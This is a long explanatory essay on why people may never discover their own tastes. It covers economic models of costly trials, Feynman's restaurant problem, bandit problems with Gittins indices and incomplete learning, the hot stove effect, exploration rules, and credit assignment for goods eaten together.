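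An agent is less likely to try something when the minimum trial is large relative to what it normally consumes. Suppose Ben can afford four units of fruit per period, which makes knowing his taste for it worth 14.2 to him. Each trial unit costs 5, so he will try the fruit if he can learn his taste from one or two units. If he needs three, the trial costs 15 and he refuses.

Delaney and colleagues worry that low income and a short life, which both make preferences harder to discover, are more common among people who are already disadvantaged. However, they note in a 2017 version of the paper that richer people learn their tastes sooner but spend more on each mistake they make before then, so their lifetime loss could be larger or smaller than poorer people's.

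### What shrinks the gain

Patience and availability can substitute for each other. If q is the fraction of periods in which the fruit is on sale, the gain from a trial is 2.5 × q × δ/(1 − δ), and Alice tries the fruit if this is more than 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, she doesn't try it if it is on sale in less than about 22% of periods. She would need a discount factor of about 0.89 to try a fruit on sale in 25% of periods, and nearly 0.98 to try one on sale in only 5%.

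An agent with a short life may also never come across a rare good. A fruit with 5% availability has a 36% chance of never appearing in 20 periods. But rarity limits the damage, because a mistake about a rare fruit makes Alice worse off only on the few days when she could have bought it.

A short life reduces the gain even for an agent that does not discount at all. Such an agent would need more than eight periods after the trial to make the fruit worthwhile. Christian, Russek and Griffiths (2026), in *Resolving Feynman's restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies*, give an exact rule for a similar problem, which they deciphered from notes that the physicist Richard Feynman made over lunch in the 1970s. A visitor has n nights left in a city. Each restaurant has a fixed quality between 0 and 100, all values are equally likely, and one visit reveals the quality. To enjoy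 the highest total, the visitor should keep trying new places until one scores above

100 × √n / (√n + 1)

and then eat there every night. The threshold is 84 with 28 nights left, 73 with seven, 67 with four and 50 on the last night.

We can check the figure for four nights. If the best restaurant so far scores 66.7, going back to it every night gives a total of 267. Trying a new restaurant tonight gives 50 on average, and going to the better of the two on the other three nights gives an average of 72.2 per night, so the expected total is also 267. If the best restaurant so far scores above 66.7, the visitor should stop exploring, even though the city probably has better ones.

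### Why uncertainty cuts both ways

If a good looks worse than bread, uncertainty about its value is a reason to try it. Suppose Alice expects the fruit to be worth 60 on average. If she thinks it is worth either 55 or 65, it can never beat bread, so she won't try it however patient she is. If she thinks it is worth either 50 or 70, the gain from trying it is 5.6. If she thinks it is worth either 40 or 80, the gain rises to 16.9, while the expected loss from trying it is still 5. The gain rises because she can ignore the fruit if it turns out badly and eat it often if it turns out well.

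The shape of the belief matters as well as its width. Christian and colleagues solved the restaurant problem for several cities, each with an average quality of 50. With seven nights left, the threshold is 73 if quality is spread evenly. It rises to 95 if most places are mediocre and a few are superb (an exponential distribution), and falls to 62 if quality is bunched towards a maximum of 75. Someone who has found a restaurant worth 74 should keep looking in the city with the superb places and stop in the other two.

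The same doubt may lead a risk-averse agent to avoid a good that looks better than bread. Suppose Ben can afford one unit of food per period, bread is worth 65 to him, and he is so risk averse that each point below 65 counts three times. He would eat a fruit that he thought was worth 65 or 67, since it is never worse than bread. Now suppose he thinks it is equally likely to be worth 51 or 81. The average is still 66, but the possible loss of 14 counts as 42, against a possible gain of 16. He therefore expects a net loss of 13 from trying the fruit, which exceeds the later gain of 11.3, so he doesn't try it.

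The wider spread also makes a good result more valuable, which weakens the deterrent. If Alice were as risk averse as Ben, she would expect a later gain of 18 and would try the fruit. A wide prior deters people from trying an attractive option mainly when they are both strongly risk averse and impatient, or when they do not look ahead at all.

People may also avoid uncertainty because it is tiring to deal with. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* describes an experiment in which 194 people explored decks of cards on four tables before a paid test. Offered a choice of two tables, they usually chose the one they knew less about. But when they knew very little about either, in about a fifth of trials, they preferred the one they knew better. Exploring brought no rewards or penalties, so fear of a bad card cannot explain this, and the paper suggests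 that the participants were saving mental effort. If people treat their tastes the same way, a newcomer to a country might stick to the few familiar foods when they have the most to learn.

### Careers, homes and partners

Delaney and colleagues expect learning to fail more often with houses, jobs and life partners, which people choose rarely and can't try on a small scale. The 2017 version adds college majors and life insurance. People seldom buy life insurance, and a policy pays out only once.

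The size of these choices does not by itself discourage a trial, because it also makes the knowledge more valuable. Suppose Alice is 30, will work until she is 65 and has a job worth 65 units a year to her. Another career is equally likely to be worth 50 or 70 a year, and her yearly discount factor is 0.95. If she can find out which by training for one year, and that year is worth only 45 to her, she gives up 20 for an expected gain of 39 over the rest of her working life, so she should try it. If the training takes three years, she gives up 57, and the expected gain falls to 35 because she has fewer years left to use what she learns. In that case she should stay in her current job.

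This calculation assumes that Alice can have her old job back, just as the model assumes that bread is always on sale. But a job, a flat or a partner may be gone by the time she wants to return. If she could only return to a job worth 55, even the one-year trial would be a mistake. Half the time she would lose 10 units a year for the rest of her career, which would turn the expected gain of 39 into an expected loss of 39. Whether an agent can go back may therefore matter more for these choices than anything in Proposition 3. Renting in a new town before selling the old house makes the trial smaller and makes it possible to move back.

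*Heads or Tails* (Levitt 2016) suggests that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices. It describes a website where people who were stuck on a decision could toss a virtual coin to decide. They made about 22,500 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job. On important questions such as this, people whose toss favored a change were about 12 percentage points more likely to report two months later that they had made one than people whose toss favored staying put. They were also happier after six months. Levitt bases his conclusion on the argument that undecided people should, on average, be equally well off either way. Delaney and colleagues cite the result as consistent with their prediction that people underrate what they have not tried.

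The participants had come looking for a push, so they may not be typical, and they rated their own happiness. It is also possible that nobody was too cautious. An agent that is exactly undecided about a trial expects its early losses to equal its later gains, after discounting. If the worst of a change is over within six months, a survey at that point would find people happier even if their expectations had been accurate.

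People facing such choices may give up trying to predict what they would enjoy. Delaney and colleagues suggest that a house buyer might instead ask whether the house will rise in value. That question is easier to answer, but answering it doesn't help the buyer predict whether they would like living there.

### Goods that are hard to judge even after use

With some goods, a trial teaches the agent little or nothing. Delaney and colleagues mention charitable donations, environmental protection and credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. Someone who pays for a well in a distant village does not see the well or meet the people who drink from it. In the model, no donation is large enough to count as a minimum trial. Experimenting has a cost and no benefit, so the donor gives to whatever looks best.

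When Alice overrates a fruit, she finds out by eating it, so most of her lasting errors are underestimates. A donor who overrates a charity, however, can go on supporting it for decades. An evaluator's report may tell the donor what the charity achieves, but the donor still has to work out how much they care about those results.

### Several trials and forgetting

In the model, Alice can learn her taste from one adequate portion. If she needs several, she is less likely to start. Delaney and colleagues give the example of a taste described by two numbers, one for how much she likes the good and one for how her enjoyment changes with the amount. She would then have to try two portions of different sizes. Suppose Alice has to eat the fruit at two separate meals and learns nothing until the second. After accounting for the wait until the fruit is next on sale, she loses 8.5 over the two meals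 and the later gain is worth only 3.9. She would need a discount factor of about 0.95 instead of 0.89 to begin. Her position is worse still if she eats several new things together and cannot tell which she enjoyed, the case Della Lena and colleagues study.

Forgetting also makes undiscovered preferences more likely. In the 2017 version, Alice's estimate drifts back towards her first guess between one experience and the next, and a single new portion restores it. She loses more if she forgets quickly, if the good is rare or if her first guess was far from the truth. Suppose somebody gives a myopic Alice a fruit that she guessed was worth 60, and she finds that it is worth 70. If half of the difference fades every six periods, she will remember the fruit as worth less than bread once she has gone more than six periods without it. Each time she eats the fruit, there is an 18% chance that it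 then stays off the shelves that long. Sooner or later this happens, and she goes back to bread because she no longer knows that she prefers the fruit.

### Other people's reports

Alice can learn what she would like from other people, without giving up a lunch. Gilbert et al. (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, asked undergraduates to predict how they would feel about a five-minute speed date or an evaluation by their peers. The students predicted better when they knew only how another student had reacted than when they had information about the event itself. They believed the information about the event would help more, so people probably use other people's reactions less than they should. Friends should also tell Alice how much they enjoyed something rather than guess whether she would. According to *A simple cognitive method to improve the prediction of matters of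 taste*, such guesses tend to be inaccurate even between people who have known each other for a long time, while the friend's own enjoyment can be a good predictor.

Reports improve choices on average, but they can either increase or reduce discovery. Suppose a friend has tried the fruit, and the friend's taste agrees with Alice's 70% of the time. If the friend liked it, the chance that it is worth 70 to her rises from 50% to 70%. Even the less patient Ben would now try it, giving up 1 to gain 5. If the friend disliked it, the chance falls to 30%. Alice, who would have tried the fruit without advice, now leaves it alone, and in 30% of these cases she misses a fruit worth 70 to her. The friend's advice raises her expected net benefit from 0.6 to 3.4, but it also leaves her with an undiscovered preference 15% of the time, when without it she would have had none.

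### Imagination and similar things

Delaney and colleagues leave open whether people can learn some of their tastes by imagining the experience. *Do We Know What We Enjoy?* summarises research in which people were quite good at predicting whether an experience would be pleasant but overestimated how strong the feeling would be and how long it would last. Being able to predict whether something will be pleasant is enough to keep Alice away from rotten mango, but it helps less when she chooses between bread at 65 and fruit at 70, because both are pleasant and only the amounts differ. She is also less likely to discover that she has exaggerated a dislike than a like, because she avoids what she expects to dislike.

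People imagine a new experience best when its parts are familiar. *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices* describes a brain-imaging study in which people chose between food combinations they had never tasted, such as tea jelly and pea mousse. They had to recall each ingredient and imagine the two together, so someone who had never tasted either ingredient would have had nothing to recall.

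People also generalise between similar things. *Structured, uncertainty-driven exploration in real-world consumer choice* (Schulz, Bhui and colleagues, 2019) found that customers of an online food-delivery service used similarity to choose among restaurants. Generalising makes a trial more valuable because the agent learns about several goods at once. If Ben knew that two fruits, each on sale in a quarter of periods, were equally good, the gain from trying one would rise from 3.5 to 6.2, and he would accept the cost of 5.

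But a mistaken comparison can stop Alice from trying a good that she would otherwise have tried. Delaney and colleagues imagine that she expects to like both bananas and plantains and thinks they are much alike. She tries a plantain, dislikes it and gives up on bananas too, not realising that they are much sweeter. She is therefore no longer guaranteed to eventually learn about every affordable good that looks better than bread.

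### Why informed guesses are not enough

Advice, imagination and comparison all give Alice better priors. Take the earlier case of a myopic Alice and many fruits with true values spread evenly between 50 and 80. When her guesses are wrong by up to 25 in either direction, 17.5% of all the fruits are better than bread but look worse. If the largest error is only 5, the share falls to about 4%. Her average loss falls further, to about a sixteenth of what it was, because the fruits she still misses are only slightly better than bread.

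The loss does not reach zero while any error remains, since a fruit worth slightly more than 65 can always look worth slightly less. Delaney and colleagues treat guesses as perfect if they are perfectly correlated with the true values, but such guesses can still lead to losses. If Alice always guessed exactly 10 too low, she would pass up every fruit worth between 65 and 75. A particular person can avoid losses with imperfect guesses, because the guesses only have to be right about whether each good is worth more or less than bread. However, she cannot check that they are right without tasting the goods she has ruled out.

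## How an unlucky trial can end learning

So far, Alice has needed only one adequate portion to learn exactly how much she likes a food, but many things vary too much to judge from one trial. A restaurant has good and bad nights, and an author who wrote one dull novel may have written others that the reader would enjoy. An agent can therefore try its best option, have a bad experience by chance and never go back.

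### The bandit problem

Statisticians call this kind of situation a *bandit problem*, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. In each period the agent picks one of several options and receives a reward, which varies randomly around that option's average. The agent doesn't know the averages, and it sees only the reward of the option it picked. Its true preferences are the real averages, and its estimated preferences are the averages it currently expects.

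The agent's estimate of an option changes only when it picks that option. If it leaves for an outside option of known value, it learns nothing more about the one it left, so it never returns, just as Ben kept buying bread. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) shows that an agent with one safe and one risky option, whatever its strategy, learns the truth in the long run if and only if it spends an unlimited amount of time on the risky option.

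An agent that leaves for another uncertain option may come back, because the new option may also disappoint it. But if the new option's real average is higher than the agent's low estimate of the old one, the agent may well never return to the old one.

### A worked example

Suppose Alice's canteen serves a fish of the day. A good fish is worth 1 to her and a bad one 0, and 70% of them are good, so the fish is worth 0.7 on average. Her outside option is a cheese sandwich that is always worth 0.45. She starts with a uniform prior, which means that she thinks every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After s good meals and f bad ones, her estimate is

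(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

Her estimate is 0.5 before she has eaten any fish, so even a myopic Alice tries it. There is a 30% chance that the first fish is bad, in which case her estimate falls to 1/3 and she goes back to sandwiches permanently. If the first fish is good, she can still quit later, and the table shows when this happens.

| She quits after | Her fish so far | Her estimate | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
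| 1 meal | 1 bad | 0.33 | 30.0% |
| 3 meals | 1 good, 2 bad | 0.40 | 6.3% |
| 5 meals | 2 good, 3 bad | 0.43 | 2.6% |
| 7 meals | 3 good, 4 bad | 0.44 | 1.4% |
| 10 meals or more | various | 0.42 to 0.45 | 0.8% |

She has about a 41% chance of quitting at some point, and nearly three quarters of that comes from the first meal. If she gets through the first ten or so, she will almost certainly keep eating fish forever and learn its value to any precision she likes.

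The opposite mistake doesn't last, as with the fruits that Alice overrated. If only 30% of the fish were good, she would keep eating fish until her estimate fell below 0.45, which is certain to happen eventually.

Even if her uniform prior accurately describes the dishes she comes across, about 30% of those that give her a bad first meal are better than the sandwich, and she drops them all.

### What patience changes

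The statistician John Gittins found a way for a patient agent to score each of several uncertain options separately, so that it doesn't have to plan for every possible sequence of results from all of them at once. An option's *Gittins index* is the guaranteed reward per period that would leave the agent indifferent between taking that reward forever and trying the option, with the freedom to switch to the guaranteed reward at any later time. *The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial, presents the central theorem that a policy is optimal if and only if it always picks an option with the highest index. *Tabular and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Gittins Index* (2024) equivalently defines the index as the most discounted reward per unit of discounted time that the agent can expect from using the option and stopping at the best moment.

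*The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices* (Gittins and Wang, 1992) splits the index into the immediate reward the agent expects and an upward adjustment for what it might learn. With a discount factor of 0.9, Alice expects 0.5 from her first fish, but its index is about 0.70. After one bad fish, she expects only 0.33, but the index is still about 0.50. This is more than 0.45, so she orders fish again.

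A simple plan shows why she should eat fish again. Eating sandwiches for ever is worth 0.45/(1 − 0.9) = 4.5 to her. Suppose she eats one more fish, then goes back to sandwiches if it is bad and eats fish for ever if it is good. With probability 2/3 the fish is bad, and the plan is worth 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. With probability 1/3 it is good, her estimate returns to 0.5, and the plan is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The average is 4.53, slightly more than 4.5.

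If the second fish is also bad, the index drops to about 0.38 and she quits. So even with the best possible plan, she has at least a 9% chance of abandoning the better food. With a discount factor of 0.99, four bad fish at the start would make her quit, and the chance of that is 0.8%.

The chance that bad luck makes Alice quit is above zero for any discount factor below 1. Suppose her first n fish are all bad. Even if the next one would reveal the exact success rate, she could expect to gain only 0.55ⁿ⁺²/(n + 2) in each later period, which is about 0.00006 after ten bad fish. Discounting makes the sum of these gains finite. As n grows, this sum shrinks towards zero while the expected immediate loss from another fish rises towards 0.45, so the loss must eventually exceed the gain. With a discount factor of 0.999, that happens after eight bad fish at the latest. Any finite run of bad fish can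 happen, so she may quit.

The economist Michael Rothschild proved in 1974 that an agent choosing optimally between two options that either succeed or fail can fail in this way to learn which is better. Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram extended the result in 1992 to other kinds of reward, for agents that consider only finitely many possibilities. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, gave a simple general proof that covers both cases. It shows that an agent that discounts the future and plays optimally has a positive probability of settling on an inferior option and never finding out that another is better.

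This result requires discounting. The survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) lists the claim that the Gittins rule leads to incomplete learning among the field's "myths", because F. P. Kelly proved in 1981 that the undiscounted version of the rule learns completely. The result also assumes that the agent's beliefs about an option don't change while it isn't choosing that option. Bose, Magdalinos and Makris point out this assumption in *Learning with endogenous information* (2021) and drop it in their own model. The rewards must also be noisy enough that the best option can look bad for a while.

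According to the survey, a plan that is optimal on average over the agent's prior may not be the best one for a particular true value. A stubborn Alice does better than an optimal one if the fish is really worth 0.7, and worse if it is worth 0.3.

### How much early experience protects a myopic agent

Patience is therefore good protection against bad luck, but many people don't plan so far ahead. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) worked out how likely learning is to fail when agents are myopic. Their motivating example was online reviews, where customers arrive one at a time, read about everyone else's experience, and pick whichever of two products looks better. A single myopic person with a perfect memory chooses the same way.

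Each product starts with N₀ trials, and after that the customers simply follow the averages. Let Δ be the true difference between the two products. The chance that no customer ever picks the better product is at least of the order of

(1/√N₀) × e^(−c·N₀·Δ²)

where c is a constant. The result requires both true averages to stay some fixed distance away from 0 and 1, and N₀ not to be too small. When the products are close, so that Δ is less than about 1/√N₀, the exponential term hardly matters and the bound falls only with the square root of N₀. Four times as much early experience then merely halves it. When the products are far apart, early experience soon makes failure very unlikely.

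Banihashem and colleagues show that customers might ignore the better product after a much milder run of bad luck than having all its early trials fail. The better product's early average has to be somewhat too low, and the worse product's average must then never fall far enough to send customers back. The obvious earlier argument relied on all the better product's early trials failing, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with N₀.

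If the alternative to fish has a known value, Alice's estimate of it never falls, so bad luck with fish is enough to stop her from trying fish again. Suppose she gets ten free fish before she has to choose. If the alternative is a sandwich worth 0.45, the chance that she gives up fish right afterwards is 4.7%. If the sandwich is worth 0.65, the chance is 35%, and it is still about 16% after 100 free fish. But mistakenly giving up fish then loses her only 0.05 per meal, instead of 0.25.

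Agents with a different temperament can still fail to learn. Banihashem and colleagues allow agents to judge each option anywhere within √(η/n) of its average, where n is the number of trials and η measures how far they may stray from the evidence. This covers optimists, pessimists, people who give recent experiences more weight, and people who sometimes choose at random. For any fixed η, the chance of failure stays above zero however many choices follow. When the options are close, it is at least of the order of e^(−c·η), again with some constant c. The bound for pessimists is no better than the one for people who follow the averages. The same results apply to agents who start from a uniform prior, as Alice does.

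Banihashem and colleagues also prove a simpler result for agents whose priors are accurate. Suppose Alice expects 0.6 from one new dish and 0.5 from another. If she is myopic, the chance that she never tries the second dish is at least the difference between the two, 0.1 or 10%. To prove this, they track her estimate of how far the first dish is ahead. This lead starts at 0.1 and moves up and down as she eats, but its average stays the same. She tries the second dish only once the lead has fallen to zero or below. The lead can't exceed 1, so if she stayed with the first dish in fewer than 10% of cases, the average would end up below 0.1.

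### When one option is informative about another

Alice may learn about one food by eating another, as with plantains and bananas. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) found the exact condition under which this lets a myopic (in their term, "greedy") agent recover from an unlucky trial.

Their agent has a finite list of candidate descriptions of the world, one of which is true. Each description gives an average reward for every option and has a single best option. At each step, the agent uses least squares to find the description that best fits its experience, then picks that description's best option.

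A *decoy* is a false description that ranks the wrong option best but gives the correct average for that option. An agent that believes a decoy picks that option, gets what it expected, and has no reason to change its mind.

Suppose mild curry is worth 4 to Alice and hot curry 6. If she thinks mild might be worth 4 and hot only 2, that description is a decoy, and she can't rule it out by eating mild curry, however much she eats. Now suppose she knows that the two values add up to 10. Once she has eaten enough mild curry to be sure it is worth 4, she can work out that hot curry is worth 6, and she switches to hot.

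Slivkins and colleagues prove that if there is no decoy, the greedy agent succeeds whatever experience it starts with. Its *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option, grows only logarithmically with time. If there is a decoy and the agent starts with one trial of each option, it has a positive probability of forever picking the option that is best under the decoy description. That probability can be very small, since their lower bound on it shrinks exponentially as the number of options grows or as the descriptions become harder to tell apart. When the list of descriptions is infinite, their proofs need a margin of error in both the decoy and no-decoy conditions, and some cases in between remain unsettled.

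Decoys exist for almost all cases in several standard families, including the one where similar options have similar values. So knowing that salmon is rather like trout may not help Alice much. An outside option of known value, such as the sandwich, is particularly likely to be the best option under a decoy, because its value is the same whether the fish is wonderful or awful.

Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2008), in *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, show that an outside option can prevent an agent from finding its best option. In their model a single unknown number determines the average reward of every option. If dishes differed only in how hot they were, that number could be Alice's liking for chilli. She learns about it from every meal, whichever dish she chooses, so both the greedy and the optimal agent settle on the best option. They then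 add an outside option, whose reward doesn't depend on the unknown number. If that option would be best for some value of the number, and the random variation in rewards follows a normal distribution, both agents have a positive probability of settling on it when another option is better.

Changing circumstances can also keep a greedy agent from getting stuck. Suppose Alice's enjoyment of a dish is a weighted sum of features such as saltiness and heat, and she doesn't know the weights. If the canteen varies each dish enough, independently of the others, she will come across every combination she needs to learn the weights just by choosing the dish she expects to enjoy most. Slivkins and colleagues prove that there is no decoy in this case. The argument can fail if one feature occurs only in a dish that she avoids.

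### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain wrote that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001) call this the *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They argue that people and organisations that repeat what has worked will become biased against risky and new alternatives, even if they have no dislike of risk or change.

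Suppose the canteen also serves a stew that is worth exactly 0.7 every time. Alice starts with an estimate of 0.5 for the stew and updates it by the same formula as for the fish. Her estimate only rises, so she never stops eating the stew. If a thousand myopic people like her try the stew and another thousand try the fish, everyone in the first group will keep eating stew, but about 410 in the second will end up avoiding fish. These people care only about averages, which are the same for both dishes, but an observer might conclude that many of them dislike risk.

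A bad result lowers the agent's estimate of an option more when the option is new, because the agent has little other experience with it. If Alice's first fish is bad, her estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.33. If she has already had 14 good fish and 6 bad ones, another bad one lowers it only from 0.68 to 0.65.

The effect also makes people too pessimistic on average if they take their experience at face value. Suppose a thousand people rate the fish by the average of their meals so far. After one meal, 700 of them rate it 1 and 300 rate it 0, so the average rating is 0.7, which is correct. The 300 stop eating fish, so their ratings stay at 0. The 700 keep eating it, and their ratings fall to 0.7, or lower if they have bad luck and quit. The average rating therefore ends up at 0.49 at most. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) extends the theory to people who choose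 a disappointing option less often instead of dropping it.

Denrell and March find that the bias is weaker in learners who are slow, imprecise or forgetful. Forgetting made things worse in the earlier example, where Alice forgot how good a fruit was, but here it can help. Suppose the effect of a bad first fish halves every six periods, so that Alice's estimate drifts back from 0.33 towards 0.50. It passes 0.45 after about ten periods, and she tries the fish again. Denrell and March point out that such learners also stay longer with options that really are bad. If the fish really were terrible, forgetting would bring Alice back to it just as reliably.

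### Exploration that never stops

To be sure of learning the truth about an option, an agent has to keep trying it without limit, however bad it looks. It can do this in several ways, with different drawbacks.

The crudest remedy is to choose at random now and then. If Alice tosses a coin between fish and sandwich on one day in 20, she eats fish on at least one day in 40 and must eventually learn what it is worth. But she keeps tossing the coin after she has learned this. If the fish is better, she loses an average of 0.25/40, or about 0.006, per day forever.

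She could toss the coin less and less often. If she tosses it on day t with probability 1/t, the loss per day shrinks towards zero and the number of tosses still grows without limit, but very slowly. In 10,000 days, or 27 years, she can expect about ten tosses, and only half of them lead to fish. With a probability of 1/t², she can expect fewer than two tosses in her endless life, so learning can fail again.

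Optimism directs exploration better. The UCB1 algorithm adds a bonus to each option's average and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is larger for options with fewer trials. It is √(η/n) in the notation of Banihashem and colleagues, where n is the option's number of trials and η grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices. The algorithm's regret also grows only logarithmically, which is the best possible rate.

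This can still lead to large losses. Suppose Alice will have 1,000 lunches and sets η to the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9. If the fish is really worth only 0.3, she will eat it roughly 300 times before its average plus the bonus drops below 0.45, and lose about 46 units. But she is very unlikely to give up on a good fish. A myopic Alice with a fish worth 0.7 loses about 100 units on average, because she has a 41% chance of losing 0.25 at nearly every lunch.

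Only some choices need to be optimistic. Banihashem and colleagues show that if each customer has a small fixed probability of being an optimist, the rest learn from the optimists' experience, and regret is not much worse than if all were optimists. For one person, this would mean being adventurous on occasional days and remembering the results. The optimists still have to be extreme, with η growing as described, or some chance of permanent failure remains.

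Another method, *Thompson sampling*, picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. After one bad fish, Alice thinks there is a 30% chance that fish beats the sandwich, so she orders it 30% of the time. After four bad fish and no good ones, she would order it 5% of the time. This probability stays the same until she next eats fish, so she always orders it again eventually. Thompson sampling has about the same regret as UCB1. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) proves that a related rule learns completely. The rule may choose less randomly as the agent becomes more certain, but the randomness must not shrink too fast compared with the remaining uncertainty.

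An agent that discounts the future loses more than it gains from any of these guarantees. If Alice's discount factor is 0.9, her best choice by her own standards is to quit after two bad fish, and any rule that makes her continue leaves her worse off. The guarantees make sense for someone who cares equally about all her future lunches, or for someone else who thinks she should.

An agent doesn't have to give anything up to learn if the evidence arrives regardless of what it chooses. Bose and colleagues model a firm that sees how profitable each new technology is before deciding whether to adopt it, so it receives information even when it doesn't adopt. They prove that its beliefs converge on the truth exponentially fast. Alice would be in a similar position if the canteen sometimes ran out of sandwiches, as it once ran out of tomato soup. If she had quit after one bad fish, a single good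 one on such a day would bring her estimate back to 0.50, and she would start ordering fish again.

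## When experiences come mixed together

Even without bad luck, an agent can also stay wrong about something it has had hundreds of times. Suppose Alice's canteen serves a mash of one portion of celeriac and one of potato. In the mash, the celeriac is worth 5 to her and the potato 1, but she believes each is worth 3. She expects 6 and gets 6, so her beliefs stay the same however often she eats it.

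The mistake matters once she has a choice. A plate with two portions of celeriac would be worth 10 to her, but she expects it to be worth 6, the same as the mash. If it costs even slightly more than the mash, she won't buy it.

Della Lena and colleagues model this problem by assuming that Alice feels only the total value of a meal and has to work out what each part contributed.

### How the consumer divides the credit

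In their model, Alice's enjoyment of a meal is

u = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε

Here x₁ is the amount of the first good and β₁ is its true value per portion. The baseline α, which she knows, is how much she would enjoy lunch without any of these goods. The last term, ε, is random noise with mean zero and variance σ², which covers things like her mood that day.

She estimates the values by least squares, picking the list of values whose predictions for her past meals have the smallest sum of squared errors.

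How well this works depends on which goods she has eaten together. The co-consumption matrix, Z, is a square table that records this. If she always has either one portion of a good or none, the diagonal of Z shows how often she has eaten each good, and the other entries show how often she has eaten each pair together. Its inverse, W, describes her uncertainty. The diagonal entries of W, multiplied by σ², are the variances of her estimates. A negative entry off the diagonal means that if she overrates one of the two goods, she probably underrates the other.

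If she has eaten only mash, all four entries of Z are equal, so Z has no inverse. Any two values that add up to 6 fit her experience equally well. Della Lena and colleagues assume that a consumer in this position treats the two goods as one.

A single plate of plain celeriac lets her separate the value of celeriac from that of potato. Her estimate for celeriac is the value she got from that plate, and her estimate for potato is the average value of the mash minus that. Because the plate is her only evidence about celeriac by itself, a hundred earlier servings of mash don't make her estimate for celeriac any more precise.

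After each new meal, she compares her enjoyment with what she had predicted. The difference is the surprise, and she adds a share of it to each estimate:

new estimates = old estimates + [Wx / (1 + x′Wx)] × surprise

where x is the list of amounts in the meal. Some shares can be negative, and even a good that was not in the meal can have one.

### A surprise about rice changes the estimate for yoghurt

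Della Lena and colleagues illustrate the rule with four goods in a line, which we can call rice, lentils, spinach and yoghurt. Alice has eaten each one alone once. She has also eaten rice with lentils, lentils with spinach, and spinach with yoghurt, once each. Now she eats rice alone again and enjoys it 1 unit more than she expected.

| Food | Share of the surprise | Change in her estimate |
|---|---|---|
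| Rice | 13/34 | +0.38 |
| Lentils | −5/34 | −0.15 |
| Spinach | 2/34 | +0.06 |
| Yoghurt | −1/34 | −0.03 |

Her estimate for rice rises by less than the full surprise because some of the surprise is probably noise. If rice is better than she thought, it probably deserves more of the credit for the meal of rice and lentils, so the lentils deserve less. The lentils then probably contributed less to the meal with spinach, so her estimate for spinach rises. The same reasoning lowers her estimate for yoghurt. If she had only ever eaten ice cream by itself, her estimate for it would stay the same, since no chain of shared meals connects it to rice.

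These revisions are sensible, and on average her estimates are correct. But if the rice was better only because the cook had a good day, all four estimates change for no good reason.

When Alice learns that a food is better than she thought, she tends to lower her estimate of the foods she ate with it, because they now explain less of her enjoyment of the meal. Learning from resemblance usually has the opposite effect. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019), a user who enjoys one item raises their estimate of similar items and tries those next.

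Psychologists call a closely related effect backward blocking. A learner first finds that two cues together lead to a reward, and then that one of them does so alone. The learner's response to the other cue weakens, even though that cue has not appeared again. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* (Gershman, 2015) explains this with a Kalman filter, which updates estimates by essentially the same rule. The learner concludes from the first stage that the two cues' values add up to the reward, so if one is large, the other must be small.

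Some evidence suggests that people revise their beliefs in this way without trying to. In *Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning*, Nazlı, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) showed people pictures of everyday objects in quick succession and measured how fast they classified the last one. Participants were faster when they had learned to expect it from the earlier pictures. The experiments found backward blocking, but not forward blocking, in which already knowing one cue prevents people from learning about a second. However, classifying pictures is very different from judging one's own tastes.

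### Mixtures that mislead

An agent learns nothing on average from a mixture of an overrated and an underrated good when the two errors, each multiplied by the amount of that good, cancel out (Della Lena and colleagues, Proposition 3). Alice underrates celeriac by 2 and overrates potato by 2, so her errors cancel in a mash with equal parts of each. If she overrated potato by only 1, they would cancel in a mash with two parts potato to one part celeriac. Because of noise, a particular serving can still surprise her, but the pleasant and unpleasant surprises balance.

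Other mixtures can make one of her errors worse. Suppose she has had the equal mash once and got 6, and has also had each vegetable once by itself. The plain celeriac happened to be poor and the plain potato unusually good, so she got 3 from each. The table shows how her estimates would change, on average, after one more meal.

| Next meal | Average surprise | Celeriac (truly 5) | Potato (truly 1) |
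|---|---|---|---|
| 1 celeriac, 1 potato | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 celeriac, 1 potato | +1 | 3.31 | 3.08 |
| 1 celeriac, 1.5 potato | −1 | 2.92 | 2.69 |
| 1.5 celeriac, 0.5 potato | +2 | 3.77 | 2.85 |
| 1 celeriac | +2 | 3.80 | 2.60 |

In the second row, the meal is better than she expected because it contains extra celeriac. She can't tell which vegetable was responsible, so she gives both some credit, and her estimate for potato moves further from the truth. In the third row, the meal disappoints her and she blames both, so she underrates celeriac even more. With her history, both estimates move in the same direction whenever the amounts are unequal but the meal contains less than twice as much of one vegetable as of the other. With a more lopsided mixture, the source of the surprise is clearer and both errors shrink.

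Repeating a misleading meal does not correct the errors it caused. If Alice ate the mash from the second row forever, her estimates would settle at about 3.57 for celeriac and 3.14 for potato. These estimates predict the value of that mash perfectly, so she would have no reason to change them.

### What it takes to learn every value

According to Proposition 4, Alice's estimates converge on her true preferences if and only if she keeps gaining information in every direction in which a meal's contents can vary, such as more celeriac and less potato. The eigenvalues of Z measure how much information she has in each of several independent directions, and the smallest eigenvalue must grow without limit. After 100 servings of the equal mash, the eigenvalue is 200 for the sum of the two vegetables and 0 for the difference between them.

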